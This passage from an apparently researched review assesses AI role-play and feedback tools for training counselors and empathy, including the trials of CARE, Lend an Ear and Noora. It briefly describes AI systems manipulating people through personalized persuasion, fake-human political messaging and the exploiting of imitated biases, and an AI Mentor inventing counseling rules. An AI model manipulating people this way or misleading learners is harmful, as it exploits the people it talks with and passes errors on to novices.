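**The gap with reality.** Designers should explain how a simulation differs from real life, and should observe and interview users to learn more about the differences. This is sensible, but beginners are poorly equipped to notice what is unrealistic. In the study of the 2025 CARE, the participant who objected that real people don't keep politely refusing advice had experience of addiction counseling. After three or four questions, the participant said, most would call the idea a good one "just to get you to shut up." A novice who has never met that kind of false agreement won't notice that it is missing. Interviews with experienced practitioners and comparisons with real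 conversations would help more. *Roleplay-doh* adds the firmer safeguard of letting counselors see real patients only after they have passed the usual certification and background checks.

To address **overreliance**, the proposal recommends that the system warn users against overuse and that developers publish detailed accounts of adverse events, including cases of overreliance, instead of totals. The reports would help other developers, but only after something has gone wrong. The warning relies on the user's judgment, which may itself be declining. Louie and colleagues cite research in which learners did worse once they lost an AI's live suggestions, and learners can hardly notice that effect while they still have the suggestions. Later systems changed when and how the help appears, which addresses the cause more directly.

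People might also become dependent by practising with the AI instead of talking to anyone. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research from Yang's lab in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. AI companions differ from practice partners, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek companions out. Still, people with few connections are among those the 2024 proposal is most meant to reach, and a warning about overuse seems to offer them little protection.

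**Jobs.** Yang and her coauthors expect human trainers to supervise AI practice and concentrate on harder cases, though they concede some people will choose a free tool instead. This is more a forecast than a remedy. Shaikh and colleagues support it by arguing that conflict trainers mostly work for extremely wealthy firms, which are unlikely to stop paying them. That may be true, but it does not cover the actors who play standardized patients in medical schools. A good Partner would do the same work as these actors, and their employers have an obvious reason to save money.

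Learners who practice with an AI could also lose contact with their peers. Some counselors told the *Roleplay-doh* researchers that nothing can replace role-play with a peer, because volunteers on online platforms are often isolated and practice gives them a chance to meet.

**Hallucination.** Because models can invent facts, Yang and her coauthors propose deploying systems gradually, as they become easier to control, and reporting failures in detail. How much an invented fact matters depends on which model produces it. A Partner that makes up a missed appointment may only add detail to a practice dispute, whereas a Mentor that makes up a rule of good counseling passes the error on to the learner.

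*Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (2024) describes the feedback model behind the 2025 CARE. Its ethics statement advises trainees to use their own judgment and discard bad advice, but the model is meant for novices with little or no human supervision, who are the least able to recognize it. The statement also suggests hosting the system centrally and logging its feedback for audits. This is a better idea because someone with the necessary expertise could then find the bad advice.

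### Deliberate misuse

Neither the 2024 paper's list of concerns nor the ethics section of *Rehearsal* covers deliberate misuse, such as practising manipulation. The warning about therapy and crises concerns systems that fail at a legitimate job, but a person could also use one successfully for a bad purpose. For example, Rehearsal's previews of the other side's reactions could help someone find effective ways to apply pressure, although an opponent that meets threats with hostility would be poor practice for a bully. A more realistic Partner that sometimes gave in to threats, as people do, would be better practice, so this risk grows as the simulation improves.

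Yang and Bernstein have each co-written a text that touches on misuse. *Social Intelligence in the Age of LLMs* (Zhu, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) outlines a conference tutorial with Yang as one of four presenters. The tutorial's section on the risks of AI agents in social settings cites research on using AI for personalized persuasion. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which Bernstein co-wrote, mentions that more accurate simulations of people could make it easier to spread political messages that seem to come from real humans.

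*HumanLLM* (2026) discusses the risks in more detail. It presents a model trained to imitate human thinking, including human biases, and its ethical statement warns that such a model could exploit the weaknesses it imitates. The statement advises against using the model for automated negotiation or political messaging.

These warnings concern AI that manipulates people. Users could also rehearse manipulation on an AI Partner, which is hard to prevent without hurting honest users. A developer could forbid scenarios that involve threats or coercion, but an employee preparing to face an abusive boss needs a Partner that makes threats.

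## Trials of practice and feedback (2025–2026)

The 2024 proposal called for trials that measure what users learn. The first large one tested CARE, a 2025 system in which novice counselors practise on simulated patients and an AI Mentor reviews their replies. Louie and colleagues presented the trial in April 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They compared practice with feedback to practice alone, whereas Rehearsal's trial had tested practice and feedback only in combination.

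### Patients that resist and a Mentor that waits

As in *Roleplay-doh*, the simulated patients follow rules drawn from counselors' comments. Under two of these rules, they respond to encouraging words with hesitation and are not too good at recognizing their own problems. They also doubt any solution a learner offers, which makes the practice harder for beginners who give advice too early. Learners see only a line or two about each patient and have to find out the rest by asking.

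The Mentor comments only on replies the learner has already sent. It marks strengths and weaknesses in eight skills, explains what the learner should aim for at that point, and suggests another wording. The researchers first trained the model on supervisors' comments, then had it write several versions of its feedback and trained it further on the best ones.

The 2025 system requires learners to write their own response first, whereas the 2023 version of CARE showed its drafts before the counselor had written anything.

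### Ninety-four novices

The researchers recruited 94 people in the United States and Britain with less than a year of counseling experience. Each attended a 75-minute Zoom session. After a five-minute tutorial, they chatted with one simulated patient for 10 minutes, practised with a second for 20 minutes, and chatted with a third for 10 minutes. Half could read the Mentor's feedback during the practice chat. Nobody had feedback in the final chat, so the trial measured what people could do unaided.

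Classifiers then labelled every reply. The table shows how the share of each kind of reply changed from the first chat to the last, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes with a p-value below 0.05.

| Kind of reply | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | p-value for the difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6* | +5.4 | 0.001 |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7* | 0.32 |
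| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6* | 0.30 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9* | −5.5 | 0.91 |

The clearest result is the 15-point gap in empathy. Its effect size is d = 0.72, meaning the gap is 0.72 times the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

The results for reflections and questions are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says that one group improved and the other did not, but the two groups' changes did not differ significantly. Everyone also met the three patients in the same order, and the last patient was reserved, which could have led anyone to ask more questions. Only the comparison between groups avoids this problem, and it showed an effect of feedback only on empathy.

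### How practice alone could do harm

The patients resisted advice but did not reward empathy, so learners without a Mentor could see that their advice was unwelcome, but not that another approach was better. After the final chat, 48 percent of them mistakenly counted suggestions among the things they had done well, compared with 14 percent of those with feedback. Some had rephrased the same solution several times to win the patient over. One explained, "I do not want to leave them with nothing."

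The practice-only group became more confident in their exploration skills, which include listening, open questions and reflecting feelings, even as their replies became less empathetic. Their self-efficacy for these skills rose by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7. The feedback group's gain of 0.13 was not significant, but the two groups' gains did not differ significantly either. Anyone who judged such a tool by its users' confidence alone would have missed the decline in empathy.

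### What the trial leaves open

The trial had no group without AI, so it can show that feedback improves simulated practice, but not that simulated practice with feedback works better than an hour with a textbook or a fellow student. Louie and colleagues compare the trial's gains in reflections and questions with those in a study of human supervision, but the order of the patients could have affected the trial's before-and-after changes.

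The scoring has its own weaknesses. For empathy, the classifier matched the expert labels 81 percent of the time, about as often as the experts matched each other. Reflections were harder to classify, and the classifier for them had an F1 score of 0.56. F1 combines the share of real cases a classifier catches with the share of its hits that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

The classifiers that scored participants were trained on the same supervisors' annotations as the Mentor, which coached the feedback group. This could inflate that group's scores, but it can't explain why empathy fell among people who never used the Mentor.

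The final test was also another simulated patient, minutes after the practice. Nobody checked whether the skills lasted or helped a real person.

### When feedback discourages or misleads

About three quarters of participants found the feedback helpful, but it could also wear people down. One participant, who received criticism on six of seven replies, felt that nothing would ever satisfy the AI and worried about becoming "like a generic text counselor". Louie and colleagues suggest grouping similar mistakes and showing one example of each kind.

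A participant with experience of addiction cases made a more serious complaint. In the chat with a veteran who wanted to see his children again, the Mentor kept recommending empathy when the participant thought the family's safety should have come first. The Mentor's training covers listening skills, and a novice might not realise that some situations call for something else.

Some participants felt less secure once the feedback was gone, a mild sign of dependence. But their empathy in the unaided chat held up better than that of people who never had a Mentor.

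### Lend an Ear

In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), including Yang, tested similar training on the general public in a much larger experiment. They built a website called Lend an Ear, where 968 people each held three four-minute text chats with an AI Partner playing someone who had, for example, lost a job or a parent.

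Between chats, one group got feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions. A second group watched two short videos by a human communication expert, a third did both, and a control group went straight to the next chat. GPT-4o scored every conversation on six behaviors. Encouraging the other person to say more, validating emotions and showing understanding raised the score, while giving unwanted advice, dismissing emotions and turning the conversation to oneself lowered it.

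| Group | Reliably improved | Reliably declined |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| Both | 26.3% | 0.4% |

"Reliably" means by more than one person's score normally varies, an amount the researchers estimated from the control group. By this standard, about 2.5 percent of people would appear to improve by chance, so the control group barely changed. The threshold is strict for such a short chat, and many of the other coached participants probably improved by less. On average, the coach raised scores by 0.98 standard deviations and the videos by 0.55. That is a good result for 92 seconds of video, which also reduced unwanted advice about as much as the coach did.

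The control group practised without feedback, like some participants in the 2025 CARE trial, but did not get worse. Its AI Partners played people who wanted to be heard and were not instructed to resist advice, and the scenarios came in random order. Practice alone therefore seems mostly useless rather than harmful in itself, and the loss of empathy in the CARE trial probably had something to do with its particular patients.

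### Does a higher score mean more empathy?

GPT-4o played the Partner, coached the participants and scored them, using the same list of behaviors for coaching and scoring. Coached participants might therefore have learned only how to get high scores from GPT-4o. To check this, Kumar and colleagues showed 150 people pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone in trouble feel more heard. When the scores differed by one point, the raters chose the higher-scored conversation 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. They chose it 73 percent of the time when the gap was five points and 93 percent when it was ten.

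So the scores track something that untrained people recognize, but the coach's average effect was only about 2.9 points. The researchers say that with a gap of that size, an observer would prefer the coached conversation about two thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the raters' choices implies about 58 percent. The raters were also onlookers, and they compared conversations from across the experiment rather than coached people with uncoached ones.

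The results are somewhat reassuring about one participant's fear of becoming a generic counselor. People in the coach group repeated a full phrase recommended by the coach in only 1.3 percent of their conversations, although about a quarter contained a three-word fragment such as "tell me more". Coached people's messages remained far more varied than those of four language models given the same task. However, messages from the group with both the coach and videos became slightly more alike by the third chat.

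Self-ratings were as unhelpful here as in the CARE trial. In 87 percent of cases, participants thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but GPT-4o agreed in 9 percent. Participants who rated themselves higher scored no better than the rest, and harsh grading by GPT-4o, though possible, would not explain that.

The experiment took about 20 minutes per person, and every conversation was with an AI. It did not measure how long the gains lasted.

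### Five weeks in a psychotherapy course

Real courses last for weeks, and students can skip what they find tedious. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 doctoral students who used a spoken version of the 2025 CARE for five weeks. The simulated patients matched each week's topic. One declared romantic feelings for the therapist, and another played down suicidal thoughts.

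A micro-randomized trial draws lots after every session instead of once per person, so each student tries several versions. Here the draw decided what happened after practice. Students either received AI feedback or did not, and they reflected either on the session as a whole or on particular replies. The analysis estimates, for each activity k:

effect of k = E[Y(past activities, k)] − E[Y(past activities, reference)]

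E stands for the average, and Y is the measured outcome, such as the student's rating straight after the activity. The reference condition is reflection on the whole session without feedback. This method gets more information from a small class, but it measures the immediate effect of one activity, not what students learned over the whole course.

Students who received feedback on particular replies described how the AI's version differed from their own, considered whether the patient would have reacted differently, and wrote what they would say now. This combination of feedback and reflection raised the rated usefulness of the practice from 4.61 to 5.90 out of 7. Both parts were apparently needed, since feedback with reflection on the whole session added only 0.05 points, and reflection on particular replies without feedback lowered the rating by a nonsignificant 0.55 points.

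Yet the activity that students valued most did not visibly improve their next session. The share of replies with strong questions was about 13 percentage points lower than after the reference activity. Louie and colleagues suggest that students were resisting the AI's advice and trying other techniques. That is possible, especially since the course had moved beyond basic listening skills. The difference could also be due to chance, because this was an exploratory analysis with 12 estimates and the result only just reached significance. The results table also prints identical figures for empathy and reflections, which looks like a copying error.

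The ratings are also weak evidence, because students gave them after only 91 of 171 practices. A software fault also hid the reflection questions in 48 percent of the cases where students should have reflected on the whole session. When the researchers included those cases, the gain in usefulness shrank from 1.29 to 1.00 but remained significant.

### A design against overreliance

The reply-by-reply exercise is a cognitive forcing function, a kind of feature that the 2023 paper on CARE recommended but CARE lacked. Students used it to review 17 replies with AI feedback. They blended their own words with the AI's in 10 cases, copied the AI's words in five and kept their original reply in two. Without feedback, they kept five of 10 replies and revised the other five.

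This looks healthier than the result of the 2023 study, in which counselors sent most of the suggestions they clicked on without changing them. But the numbers are tiny, and students had more time to think after a session than a counselor has mid-chat. Students also completed the reply-by-reply questions, with or without feedback, in only 16 of 88 sessions, so the 17 replies came from people willing to do the exercise, who may be the least likely to copy blindly.

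Blending advice into a reply does not necessarily show good judgement, because the advice may be bad. Nobody rated whether the new replies were better than the old ones. Seventeen of the 25 students complained that some of the feedback was unhelpful, and 17 wished the simulated patient could tell them how they had made it feel. That information might have helped the practice-only group in the 94-person trial.

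### Simulated clients and human role-players

Practice can also mislead learners if simulated people steer a conversation differently than humans do. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2025) examined 64 German-language chats in which a fellow student played the client and 74 in which a language model did. Both sets used the same case studies.

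The human clients spent 59 percent of their sentences exploring the problem, compared with 45 percent for the simulated clients, who revealed their troubles sooner and talked more about solutions. Counselors adapted by restating facts more often with simulated clients (36 percent of their sentences, compared with 26) and steering the conversation about half as much (12 percent, compared with 23). Someone who practiced only with simulated clients would get less experience of managing a chat that wanders.

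Rudolph and colleagues tested one older model, Mixtral 8x7B. The 2025 version of CARE has rules partly meant to prevent such quick disclosure, so its simulated patients may do better. The two sets of chats also came from different platforms and partly different students, a classifier did the sorting, and the human clients were acting. Still, the comparison shows that a simulated client can change the learner's behavior without anyone noticing. Louie and colleagues did not run a similar check on their simulated patients.

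### Noora and conversations with people

The best evidence of transfer comes from Noora, a simpler chatbot built by another Stanford group for autistic people who want help responding to other people's feelings. Noora presents a single statement, such as a complaint about being tired, rather than simulating a whole conversation. It asks whether the statement is positive, neutral or negative, and then asks for a reply. A language model grades the reply and suggests a better one if necessary. According to Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), the statements come from a pool of 330 that the team wrote or checked in advance, so the model can't invent an unsuitable one.

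In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and colleagues tested Noora on 30 people aged 11 to 35. Half were to do ten short exercises a day, five days a week, for four weeks, while the others waited their turn. Before and after the four weeks, a member of the research team talked with each participant and made statements that invited empathy. In *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, Dolan (2026) reports that the Noora group's share of empathetic replies rose from 17 to 51 percent, while the waiting group's hardly changed.

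The improvement after practice with Noora was large, and it appeared in conversation with a person, which neither the CARE trial nor Lend an Ear tested. However, the "face-to-face" conversations took place over Zoom, and the human partner gave the same kind of cue that participants had practiced with Noora.

A technical fault further weakens the comparison. The first ten people in the Noora group saw the wrong kind of exercise because of it, and Koegel and colleagues replaced them with ten later recruits. Assignment to the two groups was therefore not entirely random, though this seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

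A second study followed three autistic interns at a hospital. Their job coaches deliberately mentioned things like a mistake at work during everyday conversation, in person or by phone. All three interns responded with empathy more often after they started using Noora. One went from about 50 percent of the time to between 75 and 100 percent. The interns started using the tool on different dates, which makes coincidence less likely, but a study of three people can't show how well it would work for others.

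Noora is closer to an AI Mentor than to an AI Partner because it doesn't play a character or sustain a conversation. Its results therefore support repeated practice with feedback, but provide little evidence about whether learners need a realistic simulated person. Four weeks of short exercises may also be better training than one long session.

### Where the team wants to go

Yang's team does not present its tools as a replacement for human training. In an April 2026 Stanford HAI article, Louie said that AI partners should not take away opportunities to practise with peers or get feedback from supervisors. The trials support this caution. A supervisor could have told the participant with the veteran when to stop empathizing and think about the children, and a peer would have reacted to kindness. The article also says that empathy increased in the CARE trial's feedback group, but the paper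 does not support this claim because the increase was not statistically significant.

Louie most wants to reach volunteers and other helpers without specialist training, who often get little supervision. They may have no existing training for the AI practice to complement. The team is adapting the 2025 CARE system for community mental health centers that train their own counselors. It is also starting a collaboration in India, where the AI partners and mentors will need to use a new language and different cultural assumptions. The simulated patients in the 94-person trial were based on American counselors' experience.
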